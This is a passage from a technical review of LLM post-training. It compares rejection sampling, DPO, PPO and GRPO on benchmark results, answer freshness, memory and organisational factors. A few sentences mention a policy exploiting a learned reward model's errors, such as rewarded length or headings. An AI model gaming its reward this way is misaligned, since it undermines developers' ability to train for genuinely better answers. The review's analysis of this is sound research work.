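| Open Assistant 2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.8 | 37.6 |

These AlpacaEval 2 scores are averages of three runs. Here the rejected answers added at most 1.8 points, and there is a mathematical reason to expect little from them. Probabilities always sum to one, so for answers sampled from the policy itself,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

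As long as DPO's weighting factor is nearly the same for every pair, the gradient terms that lower the probability of randomly sampled rejected answers cancel out on average. The remaining gradient is approximately that of SFT with a small KL penalty.

This does not cover RLHFlow's recipe, which rejects the worst of several samples instead of a random one, so there is no reason to expect the pushes to cancel. The chosen answers also came from other models, which makes the SFT run a form of distillation.

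*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite case, in which the chosen answers are no better than what the model can already write. Olmo 3's pairs are based on this work. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model and chosen answers | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
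| Llama 3.1 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In the last row, the rejected answers came from the 3B model. SFT lowered the average in all three cases and DPO raised it, so the model learned something from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers that it did not learn from the chosen answers alone. Reversing the pairs in the last row lowered the score to 63.2.

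In a toy experiment, a 3B model normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81. A preference pair gives a direction of change but no stopping point, which is useful if the direction is right and harmful if it reflects a reward model's bias toward headings.

Geng and colleagues used the same Tülu 3 model as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* in their larger tests but put more weight on the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. One paper measured an average of 11 benchmarks, and the other mainly chat scores. In Geng and colleagues' tests, gains grew with the gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered until it reached the model's own level. However, pairing answers from a 72B model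 with those from its 14B or 32B versions made the 8B model worse. Both answers were much better than the 8B model's own, and training made it less likely to produce either.

Rejection sampling lies between these cases. The model generates the chosen answers itself, but they are selected to be better than its average answer, so SFT on them can still improve the model. The contrast with a worse answer should matter more as that advantage shrinks, for instance when most samples are already good.

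### From checked answers to learned rewards

Xiong and colleagues and Chaudhry both used verifiable rewards, and some of their results depend on that. GRPO ignores groups whose answers all get the same reward. Such groups are common when a program marks solutions right or wrong, but a learned reward model almost never gives several answers the same score. GRPO would then train on almost every group. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny when scores are close, it would push down the lowest-scored of four good answers about as hard as a wrong one. The reward model may also have ranked those answers incorrectly. The loss of variety from training only on accepted answers is more likely to carry over to learned rewards, since it comes from the update itself.

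The direct evidence for chat is mixed. In the RS-DPO experiments at Amazon, DPO on the best and worst answers beat fine-tuning on the best answers alone on AlpacaEval, by a wide margin with one set of prompts but only slightly with the other. DPO also differs from SFT in using a reference policy and in giving each pair less weight as the model learns to prefer the better answer, so even the larger difference may not come entirely from the rejected answers.

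A decisive experiment would hold those constant too. The developer would sample 16 answers per prompt from one SFT model, score them all with one learned reward model, and update the policy in the direction

$$w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-a).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is DPO, and at $\lambda = 0$ the policy trains only on the best answer. Intermediate values would show whether a weaker push away from the rejected answer gives most of the benefit. Because the rejected answer still affects $w$ at $\lambda = 0$, the comparison also needs a run of ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Each version should have its own tuned learning rate and several runs. People should judge the results on answers of similar length, because the reward model could give high scores to answers that exploit its errors. Repeating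 the test with a random rejected answer instead of the worst one would show whether the choice of rejected answer matters.

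## How fresh the sampled answers must be

The recipes also differ in how often they sample new answers as the policy changes. An experiment that samples all its answers once, from one SFT model, leaves this difference out. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measure it by $s$, the number of policy updates between one sampling and the next. Offline DPO uses a fixed dataset, so $s$ is infinite. At the other end of the scale, $s = 1$, and new answers are sampled after every update.

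| Recipe | When it samples new answers |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never |
| Llama 3 | Once per round, for six rounds |
| RLHFlow | Every 300 to 900 updates or so, three times |
| Llama 2's PPO stage | Every 8 updates |
| Nemotron-Cascade's GRPO | Every update |

The answers get older with each update in an interval. When $s = 8$, the first update uses answers from the current policy, and the eighth uses answers that are seven updates old. Lambert notes that recent results with language models tend to fall slightly outside the theory because it assumes fresh answers.

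### Why old answers do harm

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in its pairs, so it can't detect a change in anything else the policy writes. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three answers, which works equally well with the question about autumn leaves. Suppose a model writes A half the time, D half the time and an irrelevant reply almost never, and the only pair is A over D. The loss is then

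$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(D)}{\pi_\theta(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is 0.27 both for a policy that writes A 99.999% of the time and D 0.001%, and for one that writes A 10% of the time, D 0.0001% and the irrelevant reply the other 90%. PPO would sample the irrelevant reply once it became common, score it and penalize the policy for moving away from the reference. New preference pairs would also correct the problem, because the irrelevant reply would appear in them as a rejected answer.

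Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could ideally reach from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside its data from 11% to 23%. The proof assumes that PPO finds the exact solution to its problem, so it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong.

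The reward model also goes out of date as the policy changes, which is why Meta kept retraining it for Llama 2. An online run with a frozen reward model therefore samples new answers but scores them using a model trained on older preference labels. Meta renewed both the answers and the labels in each round of Llama 3 post-training.

For PPO and GRPO, old answers also make the updates noisier. These methods use the ratio $\rho_t$ to correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the answer. If each token in a 500-token answer has become 1% more likely, the whole answer has become about 145 times as likely. Weighting by this change in likelihood would give it 98% of the total weight in a batch with three answers whose likelihoods had not changed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few old answers came to dominate the updates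 in math, reasoning and tool-use training.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no such ratio, but it can only learn from good answers that the sampling policy produced. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that more passes over a stored set of answers fit the same target again, while a new round changes the policy that generates the next set. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. Making 64 attempts at once would produce an average of 0.64 correct solutions. Four rounds of 16 attempts would produce an average of 2.4 if training on similar problems doubled the success rate after each round. New rounds don't help if the success rate stays at zero.

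### Offline DPO against PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two extremes, fixed answers and freshly sampled ones, using Tülu 2 13B, which Ai2 built on Llama 2. For each of five datasets, they ran DPO on the preference pairs. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and ran PPO on the same prompts, sampling new answers before every update. The table gives averages over six skill categories, covering 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

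| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5). The dataset mattered far more than the method, since DPO's average varied by more than six points across the datasets.

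The comparison was even in its use of labeled data, but it changed both the algorithm and the source of the answers. DPO trained on a fixed set of answers, mostly from people or other models, while PPO trained on answers sampled from the model being trained. The team also put more work into tuning PPO, adjusting the KL coefficient for each size of reward model. For DPO, it used settings from earlier work that had done well in pilot runs.

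A smaller experiment in the same paper varied only the age of PPO's answers. Sampling took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so the team tried sampling 512 answers at once and making eight updates with them, as Meta had done for Llama 2. Training was very unstable at first because the critic's forecasts were also out of date. Once the team recomputed the forecasts and probabilities before each update, training took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. A version with four answers per prompt and four updates per round of sampling scored 61.4 and took 32 hours.

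Ivison and colleagues conclude that PPO needs fully fresh answers to give its full benefit. The evidence is weak, because the baseline in this experiment scored 61.7, while a PPO run with the same setup scored 62.2 in the main comparison. That difference is almost as large as the drop they attribute to older answers.

### DPO with several rounds of sampling

Xu and colleagues added an intermediate method, iterative DPO, which is a loop like the one RLHFlow used. They used Llama 2 7B for two dialogue datasets and Code Llama 34B for APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases.

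| Method | HH-RLHF, reward | SafeRLHF, safe answers | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | APPS, introductory problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% |

The HH-RLHF scores come from a reward model that none of the methods used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to a published model, and the APPS column gives the share of problems solved within five attempts.

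On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO to offline DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties. It preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 36 to 28, with 36 ties, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

On SafeRLHF, training in rounds with new data raised the share of safe answers to 86.7% after the first round and 99.7% after the second, but helpfulness hardly changed in four rounds. The team also tested bringing the model closer to the existing data. Offline DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, but 71.8% of the time when that model was first fine-tuned on safe answers from the preference dataset.

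The samples in the programming experiment were not very fresh, so its result is weaker evidence against DPO with fresh samples than it appears. The team describes drawing five programs per problem from the starting model and using the dataset's own solution as the chosen answer when all five failed. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all five attempts 77% of the time, so on hard problems DPO often trained the model to prefer a program it would rarely have written. On CodeContests, a harder set, offline DPO used only the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. The resulting model wrote meaningless code and solved nothing, while PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%.

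PPO's lead on APPS also depended on careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no normalization of the advantages, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, increasing the batch size to 512 raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%. The team tried different batch sizes and values of $\beta$ for DPO. Tuning mattered less for dialogue, where even the untuned PPO run scored 0.706 on HH-RLHF, above iterative DPO.

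### Changing only how often DPO samples

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, ran the cleanest test of freshness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of $s$ and with GRPO at $s = 1$. Even the offline run used the model's own answers, sampled before training began. For math, a program checked the solutions, and each pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random wrong one. For chat, each pair consisted of the answers that a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

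| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

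On math, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling before every update. On chat, sampling every 10 updates gave nearly the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 but less than half of it on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard shortfall may come from the judge, because an older GPT-4 model scored the same two policies almost equally, at 59.4 and 60.1.

Training was probably unstable at $s = 100$ because the model trained on the same answers three times before it got new ones. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and the model went through all of them in about 32 updates. A developer with more prompts could sample less often without repeating any answers.

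The math comparison isolates the effect of freshness slightly less well than the chat one, because the team also updated the reference policy whenever it sampled new answers. Offline DPO kept its original reference, so part of its deficit may come from the tighter limit on how far its policy could move. In the chat runs, the reference stayed fixed for every version of DPO, and freshness still made a large difference.

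DPO and GRPO performed about equally well with fresh answers. The team tried GRPO with 4, 8 and 12 answers per prompt, and 8 worked best. They also adjusted the optimizer to stop DPO from suddenly diverging. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, as Llama 3 had done, did not help in online or near-online math training. The term is meant to keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely, which was barely happening in these runs.

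Fresh answers did not prevent a decline in skills that the reward model did not score. After online DPO on chat alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. With training on chat and math together, it scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

### Why DPO could still beat PPO at Meta

Meta said that DPO performed better than PPO for Llama 3, whereas PPO did better in both 2024 comparisons. The results are compatible because Meta's DPO used answer pairs that came mostly from its best recent models and that people had just compared, so it was not offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that DPO with recent answers is not generally worse than online reinforcement learning.

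Meta also had people judge the new answers in its pairs directly, an advantage that neither 2024 study gave DPO. PPO has to rely on a reward model's estimate of those judgments, and the policy can exploit that estimate, as it did in NVIDIA's test of online RPO.

Meta saw DPO's advantage most clearly on IFEval, and Ivison and colleagues' results point the same way. Their instruction-following score averages IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval. PPO beat DPO by only 0.1 points on this average, even though it led by 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the older version, so it must have been about three points or more behind on IFEval. In a longer PPO run, IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass over the prompts and then declined, while AlpacaEval 2 kept rising. A reward model trained on general preferences may give too little weight to exact instructions.

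Tuning could also explain Meta's result, since three changes to PPO's setup raised its performance on APPS from far below the SFT model's to well above it.

### Fresh samples for rejection sampling

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter math model. The offline version trained on correct solutions from the SFT model, and the online version used the same loss on solutions from the current policy. They performed about equally well early on, when the current policy was still similar to the SFT model, but the online version pulled ahead later. GRPO beat both, but it used scores from a reward model, while the other two used only the correctness of the final answer.

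In Chaudhry's 2026 experiment, three rounds of rejection sampling gave 3.2 points higher accuracy than one round and closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. Both versions drew 14,016 solutions in total, but the three-round version had 7,828 correct solutions to train on instead of 6,653, because its later policies succeeded more often. The accuracy gain is tentative, since running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

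When Xiong and colleagues sampled new answers in every iteration, their improved version of RAFT came within a point of GRPO. They made several updates on each batch, so they added PPO's probability ratio to correct for answers sampled before the latest updates. The ratio helped only with clipping. Without clipping, it did worse than no correction, probably because a few very large ratios distorted the updates.

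### How much delay online training can tolerate

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) explains that large reinforcement learning systems often generate answers and update the policy at the same time on separate processors, because generation uses most of the computing resources. The answers are therefore always some number of updates behind the policy. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy on reasoning benchmarks with a lag of 16 updates and collapsed with a lag of 32. A correction to the gradients brought Qwen3-8B's average at a lag of 16 to 53.7, compared with 53.8 when training on fully fresh answers. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when a few answers dominate a batch and report stable training with answers up to 128 updates old.

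DPO with $s = 100$ used answers about 50 updates old on average and needed no such correction on math. DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\beta\,\sigma(-a)$, which never exceeds $\beta$, so old answers can't receive the extreme weights that the ratio $\rho_t$ can produce. This may make DPO less sensitive to delay, although the models and tasks also differed. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a reinforcement learning method designed for older answers matched or beat GRPO on competition math and code. How fresh the answers must be therefore depends partly on the algorithm's loss.

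### Whether six rounds are enough

For chat, six rounds like Meta's probably capture most of the gain from continuous sampling. Iterative DPO came close to PPO on HH-RLHF, and in NVIDIA's experiments the gap between offline and online training shrank with each iteration. Meta also renewed its prompts and human labels in each round, which does not happen in an online run with a frozen reward model. But the estimate is an extrapolation, because Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs lasted 1,500 updates, so even $s = 10$ meant sampling 150 times rather than six.

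The case is weaker for hard reasoning problems, where a policy has to find rare solutions and build on them. In Chaudhry's experiment, three rounds recovered less than a third of GRPO's advantage. The good math result at $s = 100$ shows that a developer doesn't need to sample before every update, but six samplings over a whole training run may still be too few.

None of these studies compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and PPO at different sampling frequencies while keeping the starting model, prompts, judge and number of sampled answers the same. Lanchantin and colleagues left out rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO, and Chaudhry left out DPO. The studies also lack the experiment closest to Meta's decision, which would collect new human comparisons in each of six rounds, train DPO on them directly, and give PPO a reward model retrained on the same comparisons. A third run, in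 which PPO samples continuously but keeps its first reward model, would show whether old answers or old labels do more harm.

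## Whether cost and organization decided the choice

Controlled experiments give each method the same data and a similar amount of work, but developers have a deadline, limited processors and several teams working at once. Under those conditions, the easiest method may produce the best model. In a 2024 post on his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert argued that readers should not dwell on which algorithm each company had picked. He said the teams were new and still building modular systems, so they chose mostly for simplicity. He wrote that DPO was easier to scale but that online methods could ultimately perform better.

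As confirmation, Lambert quoted an unnamed member of Llama 3's post-training team, who said that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO made results reproducible and let people work separately on areas such as coding and math, then feed their data into it. Those are reasons of convenience, as Lambert says. But the team member also said that the loop "performed best empirically", which would have been reason enough to choose it.

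Both accounts can be true. Suppose PPO beats DPO by one point on the same data, but DPO's simpler training loop gives the coding and math teams time to produce data that adds three points. A controlled experiment would favor PPO, but the company would still be right that its best model came from DPO. The statement includes no scores, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the advantage came from the algorithm and how much from the extra data.

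Lambert's claim about a higher ceiling also goes further than the evidence he had in 2024. His textbook describes DPO as only "a hair behind" in controlled studies, and such a small lead after a fixed amount of training is weak evidence of how far either method could go. Olmo 3.1's long run is better evidence because its scores were still rising at the end, but programs checked most of the answers in that run. In NVIDIA's test, which used a learned reward model, online training barely improved on its starting point.

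Small teams did not always choose the simplest method. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* quotes a blog post in which Starling's developers acknowledged that DPO is simpler to implement, but they still used online reinforcement learning.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

A simple calculation can check the memory argument for rejection sampling. It assumes that each of PPO's four networks has 70 billion parameters and that each weight takes 2 bytes. Training adds 2 bytes per parameter for the gradient and 12 for Adam, the usual optimizer, which stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. A network therefore needs 16 bytes per parameter in training and 2 if it only runs. The table gives the totals in gigabytes.

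| Network | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 140 | 140 | 840 | 1,120 |
| Critic | 140 | 140 | 840 | 1,120 |
| Reference policy | 140 | – | – | 140 |
| Reward model | 140 | – | – | 140 |
| PPO, all four | 560 | 280 | 1,680 | 2,520 |

PPO would need 32 processors with 80 GB of memory each, before counting the working memory for generating and processing answers. Rejection sampling runs its stages one after another, using 140 GB to sample, 140 GB to score and 1,120 GB to fine-tune, so 14 of the same processors are enough. The critic accounts for 80% of the difference in memory.

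DPO needs 1,260 GB of memory with the reference policy loaded. A developer can remove that network by computing the reference probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand, which lowers the total to 1,120 GB, a saving of 11%. Lambert says that this halves peak memory, which is right for the weights alone but not when gradients and optimizer state are included.

PPO's total of 2,520 GB assumes that all four networks are the same size. With an 8-billion-parameter critic and reward model, it falls to 1,404 GB. Developers can also merge the policy with the critic or train with LoRA, though Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF* that these shortcuts can make the model worse. Their software moves the optimizer state to CPU memory, which would leave 840 GB of the original 2,520 GB on the GPUs.

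These differences can determine which methods a small laboratory is able to run, as they did for RAFT's developers, but the differences can't explain Meta's choice. By the same calculation, PPO at 405 billion parameters would need 14,580 GB of memory, or 183 processors. Meta had used as many as 16,000 processors at once to train the first Llama 3 models, according to Interconnects.

The price of computing probably doesn't explain the choice either. Lambert estimated that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's GRPO stage for its 253-billion-parameter model took about 140,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $420,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Even a run several times as long would have cost much less than the preference data.

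PPO's engineering problems were harder to solve with money. Hu (2024), who leads the OpenRLHF project, wrote shortly after Llama 3.1's release that PPO needs fast generation and fast training in the same system, which is especially difficult for a model with 405 billion parameters. Iterative DPO avoids this by finishing one phase before starting the other. He wrote that iterative DPO usually takes 3 to 10 iterations, compared with 50 to 100 for PPO.

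Rejection sampling also separates the phases, so generation can run at any time, on any spare processors. But a developer who samples 10 to 30 answers per prompt and trains on one has to generate far more text per training example than with PPO.

### What developers can do with a stored dataset

Computing the SFT loss requires only the text of an answer, no matter which model wrote it or when. But PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ becomes unreliable when the answers come from a very different policy, so a team can add another model's answers to an SFT dataset much more easily than to a PPO run.

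Meta used this freedom to train a multilingual specialist as well as the code one, branching off from pretraining and continuing on data that was 90% multilingual. Annotators used this model to produce better data in languages other than English while the main model was still in pretraining. The code work produced more than 2.7 million synthetic examples, and the multilingual and code data all went into the same SFT stage.

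A stored dataset can also be sorted and pruned as a whole. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta did this:

1. A small Llama model labeled each example by topic, from broad subjects down to ones such as "geometry and trigonometry".
2. The reward model and a Llama model scored its quality.
3. Llama models estimated its difficulty, partly by counting the separate intentions in the prompt.
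4. The team grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality times difficulty. Going down the ranking, it kept only examples that differed enough from those already kept.

The final mix for helpfulness was 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tools, 15% code, 8% exam-style questions and 3% other languages. Long documents made up 0.1%, which Meta chose because in ablations it gave the best results on short and long texts together. A team can run that kind of test by changing one part of the dataset and repeating SFT. Lambert describes two groups that can do such work in parallel. One combines existing datasets and tries to remove examples without losing performance, while the other looks for weak skills and writes data for them.

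Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, said on the Latent Space podcast that Meta collected annotations with its largest model and used them for the smaller ones as well. This spreads the cost of annotation over three models, but it also makes the data more off-policy for the smaller two, and the experiments on freshness suggest that such data works less well.

Scialom also argued that comparing answers is cheaper than writing them and leads to better models. He credited preference training with all of the improvement in post-training. This is a reason to pay for comparisons rather than written answers, but not to choose DPO over PPO, since both can use comparisons.

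Organization also partly determined the number of rounds. Lambert points out that annotation companies deliver their data in batches, and that several short training runs carry less risk than one long run at the end. Meta's six rounds suited the suppliers' schedule and let DPO train on answers from fairly recent versions of the model.

### What has changed since 2024

GRPO removes the critic, the largest extra item in the memory calculation. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, this leaves 1,400 GB. Replacing the reward model with a program saves another 140 GB. Dropping the KL penalty, as several recent recipes do, saves 140 GB more because the reference policy is no longer needed. The remaining 1,120 GB is the same as for SFT, but running generation on separate processors requires at least one more copy of the weights.

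Developers have also stopped keeping every network loaded. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes training software from the Chinese company Tencent in which the networks take turns on the same processors. Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model in or out takes 30 to 60 seconds, while sampling and training take tens of minutes. Four one-minute swaps would add 10% to a 40-minute iteration. PPO can therefore gain much of rejection sampling's memory advantage by loading one network at a time, as RAFT did in 2023.

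Generation became faster as well. OpenRLHF used vLLM, an open generation engine, to bring PagedAttention to PPO. Meta had already used PagedAttention for rejection sampling. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier framework, on 32 A800 processors. The table gives the seconds each took to run PPO on 1,024 prompts with Llama 2 70B.

| Step | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
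| Generating answers | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Copying new weights to the generation engine | 1,158 | 112 |
| Computing rewards and probabilities | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 10,407 | 4,489 |

OpenRLHF was 2.3 times as fast as the other system. OpenRLHF's developers ran the comparison themselves, though they say they tuned the other system as well as they could and fixed some of its bugs. Faster generation accounts for only a fifth of the time saved. Most of the rest probably came from giving each network its own processors, which avoided splitting the networks into many pieces and moving weights in and out of memory. With the 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, generation accounted for 85% of the saving. The main obstacle for large models was therefore coordination between networks, as Hu had argued.

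These figures are for short answers from 2023 models. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, so generation takes up most of the compute, as it did for Olmo 3. Even with better software, online training still uses more compute than DPO.

Online training has also acquired new complications. GRPO runs that discard prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong often sample replacements, and they need more of them as the policy improves. If a second language model judges the answers, each extra batch may require unloading the policy and loading the judge. A few very long answers can also leave most processors idle. To address these problems, Wu and colleagues divide the processors between the policy and the judge during sampling, adjust the shares as the load changes, and use all the processors for training.

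Another solution is to sample and train at the same time, which means the model trains on answers from an older version of itself. Wu and colleagues report that many of their engineers find this setup an extra mental burden. Convenience therefore still affects the choice, and it now also affects which form of online training a company uses.

Whether PPO is worth running depends on its results as well as its speed. In a small test with Llama 2 7B, Hu and colleagues used the same preference data for DPO and for PPO's reward model. In GPT-4's comparisons with the SFT model's answers, PPO's answers won 63.5% of the time and DPO's won 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. PPO's answers were also 12% longer.

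### Organization in the recipes of 2026

Lambert expected reasoning models to change the economics of preference training, because a company that has built reliable reinforcement learning software for math can reuse it for human preferences. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course, he says that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. Some smaller recipes still use DPO, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. The LFM2 recipe applies DPO to data that includes some newly generated answers, before a final stage with verifiable rewards.

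In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (June 2026), Lambert discussed DPO's decline with Timbers, who had worked with him on Olmo 3 at Ai2. Lambert suspects that DPO helped Olmo 3 because its SFT data came largely from other companies' models, and imitating them left irregularities that DPO smoothed out. A company that generates SFT data with its own models would have fewer irregularities to fix. This could explain why DPO helped Ai2 and disappeared elsewhere, but neither Lambert nor Timbers cites a test of it.

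Timbers thought fashion explained some of the changes better than rigorous ablations did. His example was Nemotron 3 Super, which gained a great deal from a stage of reinforcement learning on human preferences when most developers had lost interest in such stages. He also mentioned that two recent Chinese recipes, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, change the sampling temperature during training in opposite directions, and both teams claim a benefit.

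Lambert said that an organization's size strongly influenced its recipes, although papers rarely mention it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 had three simple stages partly because Ai2 could not manage more. Larger companies can divide online reinforcement learning among teams. Each team trains a specialist model in one area, such as math or search, and the company combines the specialists into one model. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 did this through on-policy distillation, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists.

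One of the Llama 3 team member's main reasons for a simple loop with a shared dataset was that it allowed parallel work. Teams can now work in parallel and still use online training, but combining models is harder than combining text files. NVIDIA found that specialists from very different training pipelines could not simply be merged, and attributed this to developing the teachers and student in parallel. Microsoft was more cautious with MAI-Thinking-1. It trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, combined their results by fine-tuning one model on a stored dataset of their written solutions, and finished with another reinforcement learning run.

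### Stated reasons and their support

In the table, a controlled ablation changes only the method in question. An uneven comparison has published scores, but other differences could explain them.

| Recipe and choice | Developers' stated reason | Support | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT: best answers instead of PPO | Less memory, fewer settings, more stable | Uneven comparison | PPO used LoRA and fewer samples |
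| Llama 2: PPO after rejection sampling | PPO adds depth; no argument for the order | Uneven comparison, before and after PPO | More training |
| Apple: MDLOO instead of PPO | Better results | Unreported internal test | Advantage estimate and limit on updates |
| Llama 3: DPO instead of PPO | Less compute, better scores, simplicity | Unreported internal test | Unknown for the test |
| RLHFlow: repeated DPO on best and worst answers | PPO needs too much memory and tuning; fixed data lack coverage | Assertion about PPO; uneven comparison with offline DPO | Prompts, judge and amount of training |
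| Nemotron-4: RPO after DPO | DPO "unlearns" good answers | Uneven comparison; a later controlled test found no clear gain offline | More pairs and a looser filter |
| Starling: APA instead of PPO | PPO is unstable and needs many samples | Uneven comparison with PPO; none with DPO | APA and PPO applied the KL penalty differently |
| DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning before selection | Human-written reasoning may limit discovery | Uneven comparison between stages | Data, rewards and answer length |
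| Llama 4: light SFT, online training, DPO last | Heavy SFT and DPO restrict exploration | Assertion | Harder prompts and new training software |
| Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning | Contrast helps where imitation no longer does | Controlled ablation, single runs | Only the added DPO stage |
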